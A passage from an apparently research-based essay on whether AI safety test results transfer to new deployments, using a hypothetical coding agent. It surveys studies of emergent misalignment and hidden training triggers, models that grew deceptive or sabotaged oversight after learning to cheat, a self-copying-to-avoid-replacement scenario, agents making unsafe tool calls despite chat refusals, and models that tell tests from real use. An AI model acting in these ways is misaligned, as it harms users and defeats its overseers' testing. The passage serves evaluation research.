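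Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept nearly the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset led to broadly malicious answers. The second result shows that the insecure code alone didn't explain the effect.

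In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code in four model families. Another model scored the answers to the eight selected questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
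| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered the score in every model family. The Qwen models also scored lower after training on secure code, so even harmless training on one task can change behaviour on others. A developer who fine-tuned the coding agent on a new programming language, and then retested only jobs in that language, would be relying on human judgement about which tasks are similar.

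### Looking for the features inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training on code would change a model's answers on other subjects. They first showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. Training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused it, but training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features (here 2.1 million), to search for features that had become more active after the harmful training.

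One of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made their answers better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give them. The same character might write insecure code and give cruel advice, even though a person would see these as different tasks.

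Nadaf found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Before any harmful training, the same set of internal directions already separated reckless speakers from cautious ones across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during harmful training reduced malicious answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced malicious answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. These results are good evidence that the directions cause malicious answers, but they come from only one model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

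Emergent misalignment is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became broadly misaligned both times, and three more did once. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided the problem while the model kept at least 90 percent of the skill it was learning. The researchers conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with good training practice. That seems right for developers who test for it at each stage, but they have to know to ask questions unrelated to code. The two models affected both times were among the largest, so good results from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

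A shared feature also does not produce the same behaviour in every respect. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored zero for misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So whether cheating and deception count as similar depends on the safety property as well as the model.

### When small cues decide the behaviour

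Emergent misalignment does not always show up in answers to ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful, harmless conversation. On the usual eight questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were malicious. When they added a system prompt instructing the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 22.3 percent.

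In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20 percent of the recipes were for fish, the model gave malicious answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and never to a user who was bored on a road trip, though most people would consider these the same question.

The results also weaken one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave malicious answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question included a note about preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 percent.

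Some cues affect a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to guess from their meaning. In a study of odd generalisation that Dubiński and colleagues build on, Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 facts came with the same unusual formatting instruction. The trained model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when it received that instruction, and behaved normally when it did not.

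Dubiński and colleagues then tried to suppress this by adding a system prompt during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This mostly worked when they tested the model without a system prompt. But with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", some of the models claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates. The two prompts have opposite meanings but share most of their important words, and the models seem to have responded more to the wording than to the meaning.

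*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, proposes that a habit learned in one context spreads less widely the further that context is from the model's default persona. In some of the paper's experiments, an earlier round of training moved a context closer to the default, and habits learned there later spread more widely. If this is correct, two deployments can become more alike in how the model behaves in them, even if the deployments themselves don't change.

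These results show that a clean test result can depend on details that a developer might never think to vary. For the coding agent, such a detail could be the template a customer uses to write job descriptions. The results don't show how often ordinary models have hidden triggers, because the researchers all deliberately put harmful or peculiar material into the training data.

### Distances between texts

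A simple way to measure similarity without relying on intuition is to turn each job description or prompt into a list of numbers and calculate the distance between the lists. Kaur did this for the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and for 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One of Kaur's two encodings counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The other, a neural sentence embedding, assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

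| Comparison | Similarity by word counts | Similarity by sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries, with both of the two very different encodings. By other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them doesn't close the gap between the benchmarks and the real queries.

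Kaur limits this finding to ordinary use. The real queries came mostly from people with everyday questions, so a collection of harmful requests should be expected to differ from them. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers write, but checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

A more basic difficulty with using these distances in a safety claim is that jobs with similar wording can differ greatly in risk. "Delete the unused tables in the staging database" and "Delete the unused tables in the production database" differ by one word and would score as near-identical under most encodings, yet that word may be all that makes the second job dangerous. Angell and colleagues likewise found large changes in risk when they reworded a request without changing its meaning. Conversely, two jobs in different programming languages could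 be far apart as texts and equally safe.

A large distance is still a useful sign that the tests have missed part of real use. If the hospital's job descriptions are far from every test job, the developer should sample some of them. But finding that they are close would teach the developer little about how the agent will behave.

### Coverage of a model's hidden states

Since a model's features drive its behaviour, it makes sense to measure similarity inside the model. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) scores how thoroughly a set of test prompts exercises the safety-related part of a model's hidden states. It records the hidden state that each of 100 harmful calibration prompts produces in the model's middle layers, then uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which those states vary most.

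The activation of a test prompt x along direction j is

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction. One of the six coverage scores is the share of directions in which at least one test prompt has an activation above a set threshold. Others count the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, or the share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that the tests reach.

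Wei and colleagues checked that useful tests get higher scores. On one benchmark, they averaged the results for three models with about seven billion parameters each.

| Prompts added to the test set | Change in RACC coverage | Change in older neuron-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +2.7% | +43.3% |

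Older coverage measures count activity across all of a network's neurons, so a developer could raise the score by adding harmless questions to the tests. Such questions added little to scores on RACC, a newer measure. RACC scores were also about 52 percent higher for test sets covering ten categories of harm than for sets of the same size covering two.

The calibration set limits what RACC can detect. When the researchers calibrated it on two categories of harm and tested it with prompts from other categories, coverage was 25 percent lower than when the categories matched. They present this as a strength, because it shows that the score tracks the intended kinds of harm. But if the coding agent's developer left production credentials out of the calibration set, a test suite that never involved them could still score well, and adding tests that did might hardly raise the score.

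A full score can also mean the threshold is too easy to reach. On Qwen-2.5, the basic set of prompts already scored 99 percent or more on two of the six measures, so better tests could raise those scores by almost nothing. Wei and colleagues propose a way to set the thresholds automatically. Even with good thresholds, coverage measures which internal states the tests reached, and the developer still has to count how often the agent violated its permissions in those states.

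Internal measurements can sometimes reveal a problem before any test does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though their tests found no malicious answers at that level. But they already knew which feature to watch because they had studied models with the fault.

### Comparing the representations of two models

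Another group of measures, called similarity indices, compares whole models. A developer might hope to use one to argue that results for the old version of the agent still apply to the new one. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. To compute it, the developer runs the same inputs through both models and records the hidden states. For each model, the developer calculates how similar the hidden states are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two tables of similarities agree. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

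CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, and those may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the old version has two independent features. One tracks the programming language and accounts for 90 percent of the variation. The other tracks whether the job has production credentials and accounts for 10 percent. If the new version keeps the first and loses the second completely, the linear form of CKA is

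90² / (√(90² + 10²) × 90) ≈ 0.994.

A reader would take that score to mean the versions are nearly identical, even though the new one can no longer tell the most dangerous jobs from the others.

Ding and colleagues (2021) tested several similarity indices against the behaviour of real networks. A good index should change if and only if a network's behaviour changes. Each index they examined had weaknesses, and in some settings all of them failed. Davari and colleagues (2022) showed that they could greatly change the value of one such index, CKA, without substantially changing what a network did. A high score therefore can't replace running both versions on the same jobs.

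### A mathematical bound and its missing term

Learning theory has a formal result about moving from one distribution to another. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound on a classifier's error rate in a new setting. With T for the test distribution and D for the target distribution, as before, it reads

e(D) ≤ e(T) + ½·d(T, D) + λ.

We can apply it to the coding agent by treating each job as one yes-or-no judgement about whether an action is permitted, and counting every wrong judgement as an error.

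The term e(T) is the error rate in the tests, and e(D) is the error rate in real use. The distance d(T, D) depends on the whole class of models that the training method could have produced. Any two of those models disagree with each other on some fraction of test jobs and some fraction of real ones. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½·d(T, D). The developer can estimate it without knowing the right answer for any job, by training a classifier to tell test jobs from real ones. If the best such classifier has accuracy a on an equal mix of the two, then ½·d(T, D) is 2a − 1.

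The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single model in the class could achieve. It is large when no single model works well in both settings. Calculating it requires the right answers for a sample of real jobs. A developer who had those could directly measure the agent's error rate in real use and wouldn't need the bound.

Even if λ is zero, the distance term is far too large to support a claim that the agent errs in at most 0.1 percent of jobs.

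| Accuracy in telling test jobs from real ones | Percentage points added to the bound |
|---|---|
| 75% | 50 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 51% | 2 |
| 50.05% | 0.1 |

The term can easily become large. Short supervised tasks made up 90 percent of the developer's 3,330 tests but make up 70 percent of real use. Two possible models that disagreed on every short supervised task and nothing else would disagree 20 percentage points more often in the tests than in real use. That difference makes the bound on the error rate in real use at least 20 percent, even though no test found a violation. Weighting the same results by stratum gave an upper bound of 0.48 percent on the violation rate, assuming the tests within each stratum were representative.

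Estimating the distance from samples adds a further allowance. With m unlabelled jobs from each distribution, a class of models with VC dimension v (a standard measure of how many patterns the class can fit) and 95 percent confidence, the published allowance is

4·√[(2v·ln(2m) + ln 40) / m].

For a very simple class with v = 10 and a million jobs from each distribution, this comes to 6.9 percentage points. The VC dimension of a large language model would be many orders of magnitude higher.

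The theorem is correct, and it was useful for tasks in which models made errors 10 or 20 percent of the time. Its bound is loose here because it allows for the worst model in the class and adds a fixed amount to the test rate, however low that rate is. Under the earlier linking assumption, that no kind of case is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the bound is k times the test rate, so it shrinks as the test results improve.

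### Defining similarity by the violation rate

The developer could instead define two contexts as similar, for this safety property, if their violation rates are equal to within a stated tolerance. This definition specifies the respect in which the contexts are alike, as Goodman required, and it doesn't depend on whether human categories match the model's features. If the claim only sets a limit on the violation rate, the two rates can differ by more than the tolerance as long as both are below the limit.

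To use this definition, the developer has to test each context, which can take many jobs. Suppose the violation rate among the shops' jobs is 0.1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the hospital's rate is twice as high, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer would need about 18,500 independent jobs from each kind of customer. For 20 kinds of customer, that is 370,000 jobs. The developer also can't use the definition to judge an untested context, which was the original question.

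Some recent evidence suggests that a rate measured in one context can predict the rate in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They also trained models to flatter users excessively. They converted each rate p to the probit scale, on which z is the point that a standard bell curve falls below with probability p, and found that the rates roughly followed a straight line:

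z(new subject) = α + β·z(training subject).

In all 14 main pairs of subjects, the line explained at least 90 percent of the variation across models and training settings. Prediction was harder for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice.

The slope β also depended on the training method and differed between models. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers of the network and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. For another pair of subjects, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer who fitted a line to one version of the coding agent would need to recheck that line after retraining the agent.

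The lines also come from models that the researchers had trained to misbehave, often at high rates. For a rare violation, a small error on the probit scale means a large relative error in the rate. If the line predicts a rate of 0.1 percent and is off by up to 0.3 on that scale, the true rate could be from about 0.035 to 0.26 percent. The method could still help the developer decide where to test first. The developer could train faulty copies of the agent, see which contexts their violations spread to, and then check the prediction on held-out contexts.

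### Will capable models come to share the same features?

Some researchers expect the problem of unfamiliar features to shrink as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when one learns from text and another from images, because the same reality produces all their data. They checked whether two models placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. Agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper leaves open how much of the remaining gap is noise.

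In their work on personas, Mukherjee and colleagues found roughly the same lines across several model families, which gives the idea of convergence some support. If convergence continues, developers could study which features matter in one model and expect to find them in the next. Human judgements of similarity might also become more reliable, if the shared features resemble human categories.

But two models can represent the same facts and act on them differently. One version of the coding agent could recognise a production database and leave it alone, while another could recognise it just as accurately and delete a table to finish the job sooner. The two versions might represent the database identically, in which case an evaluator could distinguish them only by their violation rates.

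Convergence could make harmful behaviour spread further. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. If large models all learn a similar representation of malicious characters, a flaw in the training data for one task could affect distant tasks in all of them. They might also all learn to tell a test from real use. If a model then behaved differently in real use, none of the tested deployments would be similar to the untested ones.

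## Testing whether the property transfers to new contexts

The coding agent's developer has tested it on jobs from shops and banks, and a hospital now wants to use it. The property transfers if the agent also stays within its permissions in new contexts. The developer can check this by experiment instead of arguing that the hospital's jobs resemble the tested ones. The experiments start with small, controlled changes to test jobs and end with real jobs.

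### Changing one feature at a time

The developer takes a test job, changes one feature and keeps the rest the same. For example, it runs a job on a staging database and then on a production database. If violations consistently differ between the two versions, the database is the cause. Comparing all production jobs with all other jobs wouldn't show this, because production jobs may also be longer or come from larger customers.

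Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used this design to test whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. Each set made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools available plus wording that put pressure on the model. The prompts with tools also mention those tools by name, so the match isn't perfect. A version that mentioned the tools without providing them would separate the effect of naming the tools from the effect of having them.

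Changing one feature at a time can miss a fault that requires two of them. Suppose the agent oversteps only in unattended jobs with production credentials. A developer who starts from a supervised staging job and changes either feature alone won't see the fault. With five yes-or-no features, testing single changes takes six configurations, including the starting point, while testing all combinations takes 32. Testing every pair of changes as well as the single ones takes 16 in total and would catch this fault.

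The developer also has to check that the agent had an opportunity to overstep. If the connection to the production database failed during the test, the agent couldn't have misused the database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading the full record of what an agent did, because a pass-or-fail result hides such problems. It cites evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks.

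### Holding out whole contexts

Controlled changes only test differences that the developer thought of. To learn about other differences, the developer needs to test the agent in contexts that played no part in building it.

Developers often set aside individual cases at random for testing. If the coding agent's developer did this with each shop's jobs, every shop would appear in both the development set and the test set. The developer might have adjusted the system prompt to suit how one shop writes its permissions file, and the agent would then do better on that shop's test jobs. Good results would support a claim about more jobs from the same shops, but not about new customers.

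Reynolds recommends matching what the developer holds out to what it wants to claim. The table adapts this rule to the coding agent.

| The claim extends to | What the developer holds out |
|---|---|
| New repositories of existing customers | All jobs from some repositories |
| New customers in the same industries | All jobs from some customers |
| New industries | All jobs from some industries |
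| Later months | All jobs after a certain date |

Running one hospital job 100 times gives a better estimate for that job, but the developer still has data from only one hospital. If the developer uses a failure at a held-out hospital to improve the agent, that hospital becomes part of development, and the next test needs a different hospital.

### Why contexts are the sample

Suppose the developer draws ten customers at random from everyone the claim covers. It runs enough jobs for each to be confident whether the agent meets its limit there, and the agent passes in all ten. The zero-failure formula still applies, but the unit is now a customer instead of a job:

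(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

At 95 percent confidence, the agent could still fail to meet its limit for up to about 26 percent of further customers. This is true whether the developer ran 1,000 jobs per customer or a million, because extra jobs only make the results for those ten customers more certain. The developer needs 29 customers without a failure to get the figure below 10 percent, 59 to get it below 5 percent, and 299 to get it below 1 percent.

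A pass or fail for each customer discards information about how much the violation rate varies. If the developer tests k customers with m jobs each, the variance of its estimated average rate is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(k·m),

where σ_b² is the variance of the true rate between customers and σ_w² is the variance between jobs for the same customer. More jobs per customer shrink only the second term. Suppose that on difficult jobs the violation rate averages 2 percent and has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between customers.

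| Customers | Jobs per customer | Total jobs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.65 points |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.63 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.24 points |

Running a hundred times as many jobs for the same ten customers barely improves the estimate, but spreading the original 10,000 jobs over 100 customers cuts the error by more than half. Even with a perfect estimate of the average, the hospital wouldn't know its own rate, which could easily be 2 points higher.

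The developer can estimate the variation between customers by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of their observed rates. With ten customers, this estimate is rough. If the true rates follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, even with unlimited jobs per customer.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, made a related estimate using generalisability theory, a method from psychology that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The study ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the scaffold 0.5 percent. The estimated reliability of a single overall safety score was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1,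 with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. An overall score could therefore be almost worthless or fairly reliable, and Gringras advises against basing release decisions on it.

### Contexts picked for convenience

The 26 percent figure assumes that customers are drawn at random. A developer is likely to test with volunteers, who may have tidier code and more staff to help. Suppose only half of all customers would volunteer. Ten clean results then support a limit of 26 percent on failures among that half, but no limit for the other half, so up to 63 percent of all customers could be affected. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists convenience samples among the main threats to applying a study's results elsewhere.

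Choosing contexts deliberately is better than taking whatever is available, but it doesn't produce a random sample either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), national AI safety institutes jointly tested agents on benchmarks translated from English into eight languages. They chose some languages with a lot of available text and some with little, and supplied fluent speakers. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but passing in all eight wouldn't put an upper limit on the share of other languages in which an agent fails.

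The coding agent's developer could draw names from its full customer list and report how many declined to take part. If it can't do that, it should name the contexts it tested and claim the property only for those, unless it has other evidence about the rest.

### Replaying real jobs

The developer can also run the agent on copies of jobs that customers have finished. These jobs have the combinations of features that occur in real use, including those nobody thought to test. OpenAI's simulated deployments did this with ChatGPT conversations.

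Replay is harder with long jobs. If the agent asks a question that the customer never answered, the developer needs a person or another model to play the customer. Simulated customers make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service benchmark, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made agents look much less reliable than they were. Replay also covers only existing customers, so a developer with no hospital customers can't replay hospital jobs. An agent may also notice that it is working on a copy.

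Reynolds uses an invented study of the Ontario lawyers' research assistant to show how to judge the results. The firm draws 200 requests of each type from later files, no more than one per client, and has lawyers review the assistant's memos. It decides in advance to accept a use only if the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of defective memos is below 3 percent and no memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

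| Requests | Defective memos after review | Relevant 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

The second result missed the limit by a tenth of a point. The firm can collect more cases of that kind, but it can't combine them with the ordinary termination cases to get a better bound, because the claim is about what happens when irrelevant cases appear. The success on termination clauses didn't transfer to notice periods, even though both belong to employment law.

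Reynolds also suggests a shadow phase, in which the assistant works alongside the firm's normal process without affecting what clients receive. The hospital could do the same by letting the agent propose changes to a copy of the hospital's systems while its programmers do the actual work.

### From chat to agent

Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models tools for tasks such as sending money or retrieving patient records, and wrote 20 rules to detect unsafe uses. They counted how often each model made an unsafe tool call in response to requests it had refused in chat.

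| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call after refusing. Chat results alone would not have shown this difference. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because it used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every time it did, the use was unsafe.

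A model can refuse a request in writing while making the harmful tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an older result in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

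*Before Retrieval Begins* also reports some transfer from training on written refusals alone to tool use. In three combinations of model and training method, the model made fewer harmful tool calls without losing the ordinary tool use that the researchers tested. But each result comes from one training run, and another model also stopped making some legitimate calls.

Gringras found much smaller average effects from scaffolds. A scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, as did one in which several model instances work together. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among workers and combines their answers, and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The splitting step often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the workers answered a different question from the one in the benchmark.

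The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who tested this scaffold on one of these models and expected the same effect on the other would have been wrong.

The models in Gringras's study answered questions, even inside a scaffold, while those in Gupta and colleagues' study could take actions. The change from answering to acting may therefore matter more than the scaffold. The two studies used different models and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation. Either way, chat results are weak support for a claim about what the coding agent does with a customer's credentials.

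### Across languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the model's English responses were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 responses in the other languages were (9.3 percent). The rate ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali.

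The 375 results aren't independent, because the same 75 requests appear in every language. No language had more than eight unsafe responses, so all 35 unsafe responses could come from the same eight requests. The study also used a small AI model to judge the responses, and that model's accuracy may differ between languages. The gap is still too large to ignore for the tested model, but the study doesn't show how large it is for other models.

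Scoring also has to transfer between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an earlier joint exercise by the safety institutes, made this a main subject and compared AI judges with human ones. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and human annotators checked the AI judge's scores.

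A safeguard that helps in one language can do harm in another. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested a safety intervention on groups of AI agents in 16 languages and found that its effect reversed in eight of them, including Chinese, Arabic, French and Japanese. The paper concludes that developers have to test in every language in which they deploy a model. The researchers couldn't establish how the intervention worked, which makes it hard to predict where else it would backfire.

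The safety claim about the coding agent covers only English instructions, so the developer doesn't have to test French ones. But a customer who writes instructions in English may have code comments and documentation in French, and the agent reads those too. The tests should include repositories like this, or the claim should exclude them.

### From short tasks to long ones

A long task gives the agent more chances to commit a violation. Suppose each action carries an independent one-in-200,000 chance of a violation. A task of 20 actions then has a violation rate of about one in 10,000, and a task of 400 actions has a rate of about one in 500. An agent that just meets its limit on the short tasks would have a rate about 20 times the limit on the long ones, even though each action is equally safe.

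The chance per action may also change during a job. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites studies in which models became less reliable over long interactions, partly because earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. It also cites an attack that escalated gradually over a conversation and succeeded 56 percent of the time against GPT-4. In Lei and colleagues' off-topic tests, Llama-3.3 refused far fewer disguised questions once it had answered one.

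Most of this evidence concerns older models and conversations, or reliability in general, so it supports few conclusions about how often a current agent exceeds its permissions after several hours. The developer can test this directly by presenting the same decision at the start of one job and near the end of another. For example, the agent might find an unused credential in its first minute or in its fifth hour. If it uses the credential more often in the fifth hour, short tests will underestimate the risk. The developer still needs to run complete long jobs, because inserting a decision into a job won't reveal problems the agent creates for itself while working.

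### Across rewordings

Rewording, like updating the model, can change many individual results while leaving the average almost the same. Reynolds reports on an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median size of the net change was 0.7 percentage points, while the average size of the individual changes had a median of 6.8 points.

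Neither measure detects a job that the agent fails under every wording, because the result never changes. The developer therefore also has to report the violation rate. It should write several versions of each job, preferably using customers' own phrasing, and record how many jobs produced a violation under at least one version.

Changing the form of a question can have a larger effect. When Gringras removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, scores rose by 19.6 points for avoiding sycophancy and by 4.8 for avoiding bias. These gaps partly reflect the scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open ones. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires designed for humans on sexism, racism and morality, and found that reversing the order of the answer options made the results unreliable.

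### What answers about hypothetical situations show

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that using the answers to predict how agents behave requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that a model's answers match what it does when a scaffold lets it act. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour in one real situation carries over to others. They focus on scaffold-generalisation and argue that it probably fails, because answering a questionnaire differs from working as an agent in four ways.

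A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those an agent would receive. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A real agent might learn of the replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nothing would present the situation as a moral choice. The outputs also differ, because the questionnaire offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can combine commands that each look harmless into a harmful plan.

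The third dimension is interaction. A questionnaire ends after one answer, but an agent sees the result of each action and adapts, so a problem may appear only after many steps. The last dimension is internal processing. A scaffold can give the model a memory and prompt it to plan and reason before acting.

Some of the paper's evidence concerns ability more than tendency. For instance, one scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7 percent to 74 percent. This shows that a scaffold can change what a model can do, but not that it changes what the model is inclined to do. The studies of models that refuse in chat but comply as agents are more relevant, as is an experiment in which standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary.

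The strongest reply is that models may be able to predict their own behaviour. In one experiment, models trained on their own past responses became better at predicting those responses than other models given the same training. In another, models trained to write insecure code could describe this tendency, although nobody had trained them to. If models know how they would act, asking them is an easy and reasonable test.

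Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept these findings but think it is much harder for a model to predict its own actions in an unfamiliar scaffold. A short description leaves out details that may determine what the agent does, and the rare cases that matter most for safety are the hardest to predict. Even a model that could predict its actions might not report them honestly.

The reply shows that questionnaires could work in principle, but anyone who relies on one has to show that its answers predict actions. A developer could check this by giving the same models a questionnaire and a realistic agent test, and including some models trained to misbehave. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found weak and sometimes negative correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour in other tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that good questionnaires may be valid for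 narrow risks in chat. The coding agent's developer could also use them to decide which jobs to test first.

Testing a real agent doesn't require the first assumption, but it still requires the second. You can learn a lot about a car from a few drives because it will behave similarly on other roads, but nobody has shown that agents are that consistent. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as deception and self-preservation, covering models up to mid-2025. They rated none of the studies high on external validity, the extent to which findings hold outside the experiment. They add that, for the most dangerous behaviours, it may be impossible to run a responsible experiment that is realistic enough to earn a high rating.

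### Joining separate studies

A developer often has separate studies of the model, the scaffold and human review, and wants to combine them into a claim about the whole product. Reynolds argues that a chain of two steps can lack good support even when each step has it.

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99 percent of fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound, because neither measures whether the tool finds the relevant cases. The benchmark supplied the text, and the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them. If the tool fails to find a controlling case for 20 percent of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both percentages are accurate.

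The makers of the legal research tools described earlier similarly inferred that their tools' answers would be reliable because the databases behind them were trusted. The study that found hallucinations in those answers also found that one of the two leading products gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of queries. Checking citations for fabrication wouldn't have revealed these omissions.

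Comparing the studies on all five fields reveals this kind of gap, because the outcome changes from correct answers to genuine citations. But even when studies match in every field, it may not be possible to combine their results. In a hypothetical example, two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review them.

| System | Defective drafts | Defects the lawyers catch | Defective final memos |
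|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Lower benchmark score | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The lawyers catch 36 of 40 defects, or 90 percent. At that average rate, the higher-scoring system would have one defective final memo, but it has four. Its drafts are better, but its final memos are worse because its mistakes are mostly omissions, which are hard to spot, while the other system invents citations that any reviewer would notice.

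With B as the benchmark score, D as the draft outcome and Z as the final outcome, the correct calculation is

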